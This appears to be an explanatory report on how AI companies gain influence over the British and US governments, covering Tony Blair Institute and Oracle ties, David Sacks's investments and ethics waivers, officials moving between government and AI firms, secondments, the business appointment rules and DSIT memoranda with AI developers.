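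The government set aside more than £100 million for the library but launched only a modest version in June 2026. O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, describes it as a tidied-up version of data.gov.uk, a website of public datasets from 2010. It offers immigration statistics and records of coastal erosion, among other things, and there were no plans at launch to share personal data. The institute had asked for much more, including linked datasets, specialist librarians in each key department and an Act of Parliament to protect the library's independence.

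Oracle does not seem to have gained from the library so far. The government gave a £650,000 contract to design the library's architecture to a different company. Oracle could benefit if the library expands. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley that the library might eventually bring together personal data held by different public bodies, and that private companies should be able to use it to innovate.

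### Health data

The institute's work on NHS data is a better example of its influence on British policy. In May 2024 it called for a single "front door" through which researchers and companies could get access to NHS data, and an organisation outside the NHS to host the data under government control. Less than two months after Labour won the election, the health department invited in Charlotte Refsum, the institute's director of health policy. The department's head of digital policy, Felix Greaves, asked her to help design a public consultation on patients' data. She then joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan.

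The plan contained both of the institute's ideas. It announced a Health Data Research Service, a single gateway to health data. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, would host the service. The government and Wellcome are providing up to £600 million. The service should begin work by December 2026 and be fully running by December 2030.

Here the institute made specific proposals and got a formal role in developing the policy, and the government adopted what it had proposed. The institute may well have made a difference. But other people were also working on the problem, including Cathie Sudlow, a professor at Edinburgh who wrote a review of British health data for the government. To show how much the institute contributed, someone would have to compare successive drafts of the plan with the institute's advice and everyone else's.

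Connecting the policy to Ellison would take still more evidence. The NHS has records going back to 1948, and some estimates put their commercial value at up to £10 billion a year, so Oracle has an obvious interest in who can use them. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the reporters that the institute wanted to "outsource to our buddies" instead of building skills within the NHS. Yet the government chose a charity to host the new service. Whether Oracle benefits will depend on the contracts the service awards.

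The government responded to the investigation by saying it consults many groups and publishes details of ministers' meetings every quarter. Those lists could show that Blair met Kyle, but the reporters needed freedom-of-information requests to learn what Blair had said.

### A financial interest of its own

TBI may now have its own reason to promote AI to governments. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, January 2026) reports that the institute has set up an AI Incubator to develop products it hopes to sell to governments. The article relies mostly on unnamed current and former staff, and the institute declined to comment. A public job advertisement confirms that the incubator exists and that it wants engineers to "evangelise" for good practice in applied AI across the public sector.

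The sources said Ellison had planned to fund the incubator but changed his mind, so the institute took the money from its other work. It laid off dozens of people in late 2025. If the sources are right, Ellison doesn't simply dictate the institute's interest in AI, because it went ahead with a costly AI project he had declined to fund. One former employee said Blair saw the incubator as his legacy.

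The incubator also creates a conflict of interest unrelated to Oracle. Its unfinished products reportedly include a dashboard that would use AI to advise political leaders on decisions. In September 2026 the institute published a report urging governments to build AI systems to identify threats, test policies before leaders commit to them and help leaders decide, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). The institute also called for secure data systems shared between departments. A government that followed this advice would be a likely customer for the incubator if its products worked, but a former employee said in January that they existed only "on PowerPoint slides".

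## Who moves between AI companies and the US government?

Technology investors and executives advise President Trump on AI while keeping their business interests, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have later worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. The most disputed case is David Sacks, who was Trump's main AI adviser for over a year while remaining a partner in a venture capital firm. Public records show which jobs people took and, less completely, what they owned, but rarely whether any of this changed a decision.

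### The rules

The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. It also covers the finances of their spouses, business partners and outside employers, and of any company they are negotiating with for a job. A "matter" can be a decision about one company or a rule for one industry, but not a broad policy that affects many kinds of business.

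An official whose investment creates a conflict of interest can sell it, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. To grant a waiver, the agency that appointed the official must find that the investment is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's work. The agency consults the Office of Government Ethics but makes the decision itself, as Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted in a 2025 letter to the ethics office.

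A special government employee is an official appointed to work up to 130 days in a year. Section 208 applies to these officials too, but some other rules are looser. Unlike regular officials, they can accept pay from a private employer for time they spend working for the government, according to a letter to Sacks from Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

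Section 207 of the same code permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the federal government on a contract, investigation or other specific case they worked on in office. For two years, the ban also covers cases that were under their authority in their last year, even if they did no work on them. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and the limit is two years for cabinet members and the most senior White House staff. Special government employees avoid the one-year limit if they worked fewer than 60 days in their final year.

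Under these limits, a former White House adviser can still join an AI company the next day, plan its lobbying campaign and tell colleagues whom to call, as long as the adviser doesn't make the calls. The adviser can also lobby Congress immediately. The lifetime ban rarely affects AI policy work because it covers only specific cases, not national strategies or bills.

### What David Sacks owned

Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks wanted to spend half his time on policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, so he became an unpaid special government employee and stayed at Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded in 2017.

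The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reported that Sacks, directly or through Craft, had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The reporters took the holdings from his ethics filings and checked how the companies described themselves. One of his waivers classified only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The Times counted those 438 because they promoted AI products or services, and 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names.

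The White House said in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", though many probably would. Almost every software company now advertises some AI feature, so 449 is probably too high a count of the companies that AI policy could significantly affect. But 11 is too low, since the waiver put Palantir and CrewAI among the rest.

The filings don't give the value of the investments, which matters more than their number because one large stake could create a stronger conflict of interest than hundreds of tiny ones. They also omit when Sacks sold the assets he had promised to sell, so outsiders can't tell whether he made or lost money from his time in government.

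### The waivers

Sacks received two waivers in March 2025. The cryptocurrency waiver covered "any conflict of interest" in general policy on the digital asset industry, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, Fortune (2025) reported. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies came to less than 3.8% of his investments, which could mean up to $38 million for someone with $1 billion invested. Warren had to ask the ethics office what the total was.

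The White House posted the AI waiver online in June. It said Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI and cloud companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). It also said he had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict. This can be true even if he kept 449 AI-related investments, because the White House did not think most of those companies raised a conflict.

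Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", because they gave Sacks permission to do things that would normally break criminal law.

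Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. He said on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with other investors, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* reports that his lawyers argued Congress had created the special government employee role to bring in private-sector experts. They also accused the Times of playing down similar conflicts among Democrats who had held the same status, such as former Biden adviser Anita Dunn.

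Sacks could have had a reason to favour the companies he kept even if he lost money overall. He may well have lost money, since anyone who sold AI shares in early 2025 could have missed large gains. Craft, for example, owned 7.8% of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers. That stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Congress passed in July 2025, and BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo".

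Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. This is limited reassurance, because the White House made the final decision and Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver.

### How many days did he work?

Warren and her colleagues wrote to Sacks in September 2025 to ask whether he had gone over the 130-day limit. If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached it on 25 July. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he did government work.

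A year has about 260 weekdays, so someone who worked half of them would reach 130. Sacks could have complied, but only if he did almost no government work on his other days. The ethics office counts any day with more than minimal work, so an afternoon of White House calls from California would count as a day. The letter asked for a list of the days he had worked, because the government had not published one.

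On 26 March 2026 Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

### The science council

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 other members. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Marc Andreessen, one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, is also a member, as are Larry Ellison and Sacks's podcast co-host David Friedberg. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist among the first appointees, which the American Institute of Physics called a striking departure from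 earlier councils. The White House said it would appoint more members.

The council can recommend policies but can't make rules, so its members have less direct power than Sacks had before. The conflict-of-interest law is also more lenient for special government employees on advisory committees. They can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, however large their investments are.

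Sacks remained influential after leaving his White House job. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026. In October, Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), but Sacks stayed on as co-chair of the science council.

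Craft is also connected to Innovation Council, the advocacy group that planned to spend $100 million in the midterms. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found from a Utah company filing that two of the three directors of the group's political arm are Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees could sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The $100 million never appeared, and the group dissolved its political committee before it had raised or spent anything.

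### Officials who joined OpenAI and Anthropic

The table lists some officials who have moved to the two companies. The details come mainly from Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, The Daily Beast and the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates ties between business and the executive branch.

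| Person | Work in government | Work for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Main author of Trump's AI Action Plan | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy for Trump's national cyber director | OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Led federal testing of AI safety | Director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation |
| Chris Liddell | Policy official in Trump's first term | Director, Anthropic |
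| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator on Biden's National Security Council | Anthropic |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Adviser on Biden's National Economic Council | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | Biden's special adviser on AI | Adviser to Anthropic |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security under Biden | Head of work with federal civilian agencies, Anthropic |

Sihao Huang also moved from government to Anthropic. Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks at the White House, left for a new policy institution.

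Ball's job is the most openly about policy. He joined OpenAI in July 2026 and wrote that his team would "help the company's leadership shape frontier AI policy". The team's subjects include catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and relations between AI companies and governments. He also remained a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to a profile in the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). People who read his work for the think tank may not realise that OpenAI employs him.

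OpenAI has also hired former government staff to work on state policy. In September 2026 it announced that Jessica Schumer would run its policy work in the Northeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Schumer was chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats. The company chose Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, for the Southeast.

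### How common are these moves?

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), last updated in August, found more than 100 former senior Biden staff at companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. This is the best count, but it covers only one administration.

The project is worried about the next Democratic administration, so it looks for senior Democrats who are likely to return to power. It argues that AI companies are hedging their bets by hiring them. The tracker is useful for finding out who went where, but it can't show whether Democrats make such moves more often than Republicans, because it leaves Republicans out. The project profiles Trump officials separately.

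The tracker also cannot show that AI companies hire unusually many former officials. Presidents fill roughly 4,000 political posts, and most of those people need new jobs when an administration ends. A fair comparison would also count how many of Biden's senior staff went to banks, law firms and universities. Many jobs at Amazon and Meta have little to do with AI policy. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that some officials who left had planned to stay and may have been pushed out.

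### How a move could change policy

The revolving door between AI companies and the US government could affect policy in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence: through an official's investments, the hope of a future job, access to former colleagues, or a shared outlook.

If an official favours companies because he owns part of them, the evidence would be in his holdings and his decisions. Investigators would need the value of each investment and the dates of any sales, which are missing from Sacks's filings. Sacks had stakes across the industry, so almost any policy that helped AI companies would have helped a company he had a stake in. It would be more telling if he had supported a rule that helped one of these companies at the expense of a competitor in which he had no stake.

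An official who hopes for a job at an AI company might go easy on it while still in government. The evidence would be the dates of job talks, any record of the official stepping aside from decisions about the company, and a change in the official's positions once talks began. Ball's case offers little support for this suspicion. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, almost a year before he joined OpenAI, and he worked at a think tank in between. Buchanan had an even longer gap between his work on the 2022 chip export controls and his role as an adviser to Anthropic. But an official could also go easy on companies just to stay employable in the industry, without talking to any of them about a job, and there would be no record of that motive.

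Former officials can also help a company reach people still in government. These contacts should show up in calendars, visitor logs, emails and lobbying reports, although some lobbying reports may leave out a lobbyist's earlier government job. If a hire brings access, the company should meet with the person's old office more often after the hire than before.

The same thing can happen while someone is still in office. In 2025 two of Sacks's co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* toured the White House, and the podcast interviewed the treasury and commerce secretaries there or soon afterwards. Before a White House AI summit that July, *All-In* asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to prevent *All-In* from being the only host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and that the podcast lost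 money on the summit.

Connections to one administration can also hurt a company under the next. Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. In June 2025 the company nearly hired a Republican to lead its government relations, but promoted Sarah Heck instead. It later put Liddell on its board and used lobbying firms with ties to both parties. Counting the former officials on Anthropic's staff would therefore overstate its access to the White House, because some of those hires had reduced it.

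A shared outlook is the hardest of the four to separate from ordinary politics. An official who has spent decades investing in technology may sincerely think light rules are best, and would still think so after selling every share. What the person said before taking office or joining the company would be evidence of this. Sacks had been a technology investor for more than 20 years before he advised Trump, and Trump presumably chose him partly because they agreed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a critic of Sacks, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was with Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest.

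Sacks doesn't support everything the leading AI companies want, either. In autumn 2026 he strongly opposed their calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, warning that this would lead to regulatory capture. He told technology leaders who wanted to slow down that they didn't need "anyone else's permission". As an investor in hundreds of smaller companies, he may have had a financial reason to oppose a slowdown that the largest ones had helped design, but his position was consistent with similar accusations he had made against Anthropic a year earlier.

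Comparing Sacks with colleagues who shared his general views but owned no AI companies could help separate the influence of his outlook from that of his investments. The Times reports that his plan to send 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates alarmed some White House officials, who feared that China would get access to them. So not everyone in the administration shared his position. But those officials may have cared more about security than he did from the start, and Hoffman said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

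### The case for hiring from industry

Governments need people who understand frontier models. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, found that the vast majority of American AI security experts work outside government, in companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together employ hundreds of researchers on safety, security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). According to the report, the government's normal hiring and security clearance processes are too slow to bring such people in during a crisis. A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to check those companies' claims.

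In April 2026, the Commerce Department nearly hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. It had chosen him but then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so Burns's old job may have counted against him.

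The shortage of technical staff is a good reason to hire researchers like Burns, but a weaker reason to let an adviser keep hundreds of investments. If Sacks had sold all his investments, his knowledge of the industry would have been just as useful to Trump. But he might not have taken the job on those terms. Warren's letter cites reports that the administration scaled back his role because he didn't want to leave Craft, and many private investments are hard to sell quickly at a fair price.

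Hiring former officials can also be more innocent than it looks. A company that wants to understand a new rule has good reason to employ someone who helped write it, and former officials don't always agree with what their new employers have done. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, for example, Ball questioned the campaign against Alex Bores that the company's president had helped to fund. Because he said this before he started, it is better evidence of whom OpenAI was willing to hire than of what he would argue for as an employee.

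## How do AI companies gain access to the British government?

AI companies gain access to the British government by meeting ministers, signing voluntary agreements with departments and hiring former ministers. DSIT, the technology department that led on AI until July 2026, has also borrowed staff from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and consultancy. Public records show much of this access but seldom what anyone asked for.

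### Staff on loan

In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while another remains the employer. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that TBI, Faculty and the Ellison Institute of Technology had all placed people in DSIT. The civil servant in the headline is Laura Gilbert, who moved between government, the Ellison Institute and TBI as follows:

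1. Gilbert worked at Number 10 from September 2020 as the founding director of its data science team. In 2023 she also created the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector.
2. She left Number 10 in January 2025. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* gives her next employer as the Ellison Institute, which lent her to TBI for one day a week and to DSIT for another.
3. After four months she left DSIT and became TBI's head of AI.

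Shone wrote that TBI had hired Gilbert and then sent her "straight back" to her old job. Gilbert told openDemocracy (2026), the news site that published the story, that she had returned briefly on secondment from the Ellison Institute to help her team move into DSIT and to hand over to an interim replacement. TBI also said she had agreed to help oversee the transfer. The Ellison Institute did not respond. The OpenUK biography supports Gilbert's account of who employed her, and one day a week as an adviser doesn't sound like her old job. But Larry Ellison funds both institutes, so the possible conflict of interest is much the same whichever one sent her.

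The rules on jobs after government are meant to stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Someone on secondment works alongside those colleagues and doesn't need to lobby from outside, which openDemocracy called a potential loophole. But it is sensible to want a handover from the person who built the team, and nothing published shows that Gilbert used the arrangement to help Ellison's company, Oracle.

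TBI also paid for its senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Shone reports that Westgarth claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy. But in the words openDemocracy quotes, Westgarth says only that he advised on "delivering" the plan and gave "strategic steer" on its priorities. The government published the plan in January 2025, two months after he arrived, so he must have spent most of his time there carrying it out. TBI said the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

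During the 2024 election campaign, before Peter Kyle became technology secretary, Faculty lent his office a member of staff one day a week for two months. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000, or about £600 an hour, which is probably closer to what a consultancy charges clients than to a wage. In October 2024 Faculty sent a mid-level employee to Kyle's department, DSIT, for four months. The company has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million with the education department and £4.5 million with the housing ministry. Neither is with DSIT, and no evidence connects them to the secondment. The government would not say what the Faculty employee worked on, and the company did not comment.

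Another consultancy, Public Digital, lent Kyle a senior employee, Emily Middleton, before the election. She later joined DSIT as a senior civil servant on a salary of at least £125,000. TBI paid for Kyle to attend its programme on science and technology policy in Brussels in 2023. The following year the Labour donor Lord Sainsbury and the consulting firm Hakluyt paid for Kyle's trip to the United States, where he met Oracle and other technology companies.

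Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told openDemocracy that Britain would not get a strategy for digital independence by asking TBI and Ellison Institute staff to help write its policy. The government answered that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from British universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules applied to everyone on secondment.

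The Office for National Statistics, like DSIT, has used Ellison Institute staff. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, it listed three secondees since July 2024, including one from the Ellison Institute until May 2027 (ONS's *FOI reference*). The other two came from the NHS and New Zealand's statistics agency, which shows that secondments are ordinary. But unlike those public bodies, the Ellison Institute has a donor with products to sell.

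### The business appointment rules

Under the business appointment rules, ministers must seek advice before taking outside jobs for two years after they leave office. The rules also cover civil servants at every level. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials. It closed on 13 October, and three kinds of body now handle applications:

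| Who is leaving | Who handles the application |
|---|---|
| Ministers | The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards |
| The most senior civil servants and special advisers | Civil Service Commission |
| Other civil servants | Their own department |

Departments handle the vast majority of cases, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). In one case, DSIT (2026) recorded that Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and started at TBI as an applied AI engineer on 13 April. The department told him to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve TBI while he was still a civil servant. TBI has its own AI incubator and was hiring from a government team that does similar work.

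The reform's one new penalty is that the government will ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission to take on post-government jobs function from mid-September*. Severance is normally three months' ministerial salary, which would not deter someone with a well-paid offer from a technology company. Markson (2025) reported in *The end of Acoba* that Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, warned that restructuring was not enough and that the rules themselves needed to be simpler and stronger.

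### Rishi Sunak and George Osborne

Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, took paid, part-time jobs as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its advice on both jobs that October, days before it closed. Sunak said he would give all his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job set five conditions, and ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job set nearly identical ones. Sunak could not:

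- use privileged information from his time in office;
- lobby the British government for the company, or use his contacts to help it;
- advise the company on bids or contracts with the government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister;
- start any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

Unlike the American rules, these conditions also limited what Sunak could tell the companies in private. But breaking the American law is a crime, while ACOBA called it Sunak's "personal responsibility" to manage the propriety of the appointment. Nobody outside the two companies can easily check what he says in their meetings.

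All the conditions except the ban on using privileged information ran for two years from Sunak's last day in office and ended in July 2026. These rules no longer stop him from approaching ministers for either company, but a separate ban on paid lobbying applies to MPs.

ACOBA found no sign that either job was a reward. Sunak's only recorded meeting with Anthropic as prime minister was a May 2023 discussion with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other business leaders. He dealt more with Microsoft and announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain that November, but he also took a competition law through Parliament that could hurt its cloud business. In both cases ACOBA was more concerned that a former prime minister could appear to give companies unfair access to government when they were lobbying hard over how to regulate AI.

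George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI in January 2026. He is managing director and head of OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on data centres and other AI infrastructure. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced the appointment in December 2025 and said governments needed help understanding how AI fits into their economies and public services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025).

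No business appointment conditions applied to Osborne, because he had left government more than nine years earlier and the rules cover only two years. His job is to deal with governments, while Sunak promised to have no contact with the British government. The rules therefore do not restrict the former minister whose work involves much more of the contact they are meant to control. A two-year limit makes more sense for information, which goes out of date, than for friendships and reputation, which may last.

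### Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and then advised the prime minister on carrying it out. He also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups. The plan was meant to increase the use of AI across the economy, so an investor in AI companies could gain from it even if his advice was honest.

In December 2025 an MP asked DSIT to list the people its ministers had appointed directly. Murray's answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), shows that Clifford worked one day a week and that his term would end on 13 January 2026. It gives the start date as January 2024, which is probably a mistake for January 2025, since the Conservatives were still in power in January 2024.

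The MP did not ask about Clifford's investments, and Clifford's entry in the list doesn't mention them or any safeguards. To judge the safeguards, the public would need a list of his holdings, the dates of any sales, and a record of the decisions he stayed out of. David Sacks's waivers in the United States omitted a lot, but they at least described what he had sold and why the White House thought the rest was acceptable.

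DSIT's published records show that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met Entrepreneur First in October 2025, while Clifford was still an adviser, to discuss AI start-ups and investment. Narayan met many other investors that autumn, so the meeting was not unusual. But a published list of Clifford's interests and the matters he had stepped back from would let readers see whether he had any part in arranging it.

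### Who ministers meet

The quarterly lists that British departments publish of ministers' meetings give the date, the organisation and a short description of the purpose.

DSIT (2026) listed 34 entries for Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, between October and December 2025. The table compares her meetings with a single organisation or person, except for telecoms companies, trade bodies and regulators. It counts a repeated entry once.

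| Whom Kendall met | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | At least 13 | Mostly the Budget, investment and infrastructure |
| Record companies and musicians | 3 | AI and copyright |
| Charities, unions and consumer campaigners | 3 | Women in technology, AI and jobs, telecoms prices |

Five of the 13 entries for technology companies are from 26 November and have the same purpose, to discuss the industry's reaction to the Budget. If these were a single event, the count would fall to nine. Adding the newspaper publisher News UK would raise the creative industries' count to four. Technology companies are still well ahead either way, although one would expect the technology secretary to meet many of them.

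Narayan's list leans more heavily towards companies. He had at least 25 meetings with individual AI, chip and computing companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He also met Andreessen Horowitz, a leading funder of the American campaign for light AI rules. At least six of his meetings were with charities and campaign groups, and online safety was on the agenda at all six. These groups had access to the AI minister, but mostly on a subject the government had already legislated on.

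Counting entries can also understate a group's access. In March 2025 Kyle discussed AI and copyright with 17 representatives of the creative industries and three MPs, and this was recorded as one entry. The topic of a meeting matters too, since three meetings about copyright may influence AI policy more than five about the Budget.

Other published counts use different methods. Ministers and senior officials had 161 recorded meetings with the technology industry between July and December 2024, about six a week, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (Stacey and Milmo, 2025) found that Kyle alone had 28 meetings with people from or representing the industry in six months, nearly 70% more than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google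 and Amazon* (2025) counted his meetings with any of seven American companies and found 15 in the first three months of 2025.

Bathgate reported in *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* that Kyle said he would not apologise for meeting technology companies because "that is my job". His 28 meetings in six months, described there as "about twice a week", work out to about once a week. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, complained that smaller companies were being squeezed out. It objected to Kyle's choice of companies, since its own members wanted meetings too.

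The lists give very little detail about what happened in the meetings. For example, the entry for Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 30 July 2025 says it was "to discuss AI". Other documents can provide much more detail. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that the government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" Labour's new AI policy a few weeks after the 2024 election. Kyle also said he would "advocate" for Amazon with the competition regulator, which was investigating the company at the time. The regulator later dropped the case, but the documents don't show that Kyle caused the decision.

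Some meetings do not appear in the published lists. Varun Chandra, a business adviser at Number 10, held 16 undisclosed meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025, according to The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*. He discussed AI and changes to regulation, and in one meeting offered to help an executive meet the prime minister. An adviser who can arrange such a meeting may matter more to a company than a junior minister whose meetings are disclosed.

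### Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In 2025, DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three leading AI developers, setting out what DSIT and the developer intend to do together.

| | Anthropic (February) | OpenAI (July) | Google DeepMind (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore how AI could help people find government information online | Look for uses across government, including in justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and seek to develop a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum |
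| Research and investment | Support start-ups and universities, and use the company's data on how people use AI | Explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Give British scientists priority access to its AI research tools |
| Security | Continue joint research with the AI Security Institute | Possibly start a new programme for sharing technical information | Give the institute priority technical access to frontier models |

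In each agreement, the companies made more specific commitments than DSIT did. DSIT mostly agreed to collaborate and explore, and promised no money, no purchases and no particular approach to regulation. But the companies got regular contact with officials who were deciding how the state would use AI, and a chance to learn what departments might want to buy.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI are short and have no end date. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) lasts 36 months and covers future sales more carefully. Both sides agree that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government work, and that they do not intend to create conflicts of interest.

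A procurement contract, by contrast, obliges a supplier to deliver something and the government to pay for it, usually after rival suppliers have had a chance to bid. But a memorandum can also involve money. Microsoft's memorandum with the government's central buying agency sets prices and discounts for about £9 billion of spending over five years. Departments then buy Microsoft's products through separate contracts.

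Anthropic's agreement led to further work. DSIT chose the company to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find jobs and training. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. The company may have been the best candidate, but months of working with DSIT could also have given it an advantage over rivals, whatever the memorandum says about procurement. Finding out would require knowing which other companies DSIT considered and what those companies knew about the project beforehand.

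These agreements commit companies to little, as OpenAI's shows. In 2026 OpenAI pulled out of one of the first big projects in the AI Growth Zones, a planned data centre campus with the British company Nscale. It blamed regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan disputed that Britain's rules and electricity prices were prohibitive. Ministers have a reason to listen to a company that can invest elsewhere, even if it doesn't employ a former chancellor.

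In June 2026, shortly before the change of prime minister, the government also signed a joint statement with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on working closely together, as part of a push to get more businesses to use AI.

### What changed under Andy Burnham

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT and moved overall AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office. He also created an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI to go with it, both in the new office that serves him and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Narayan now works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Companies that want to influence AI strategy therefore have more reason to seek out the people around the prime minister, and Chandra's case suggests that meetings with the prime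 minister's advisers can stay out of public view. Clifford, by then a former adviser, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

Burnham also removed Kendall and other senior ministers. Anyone who left government then is subject to the business appointment rules until July 2028. If Kendall wanted to work for Google, whose memorandum she signed, she would first have to seek advice from the independent adviser.

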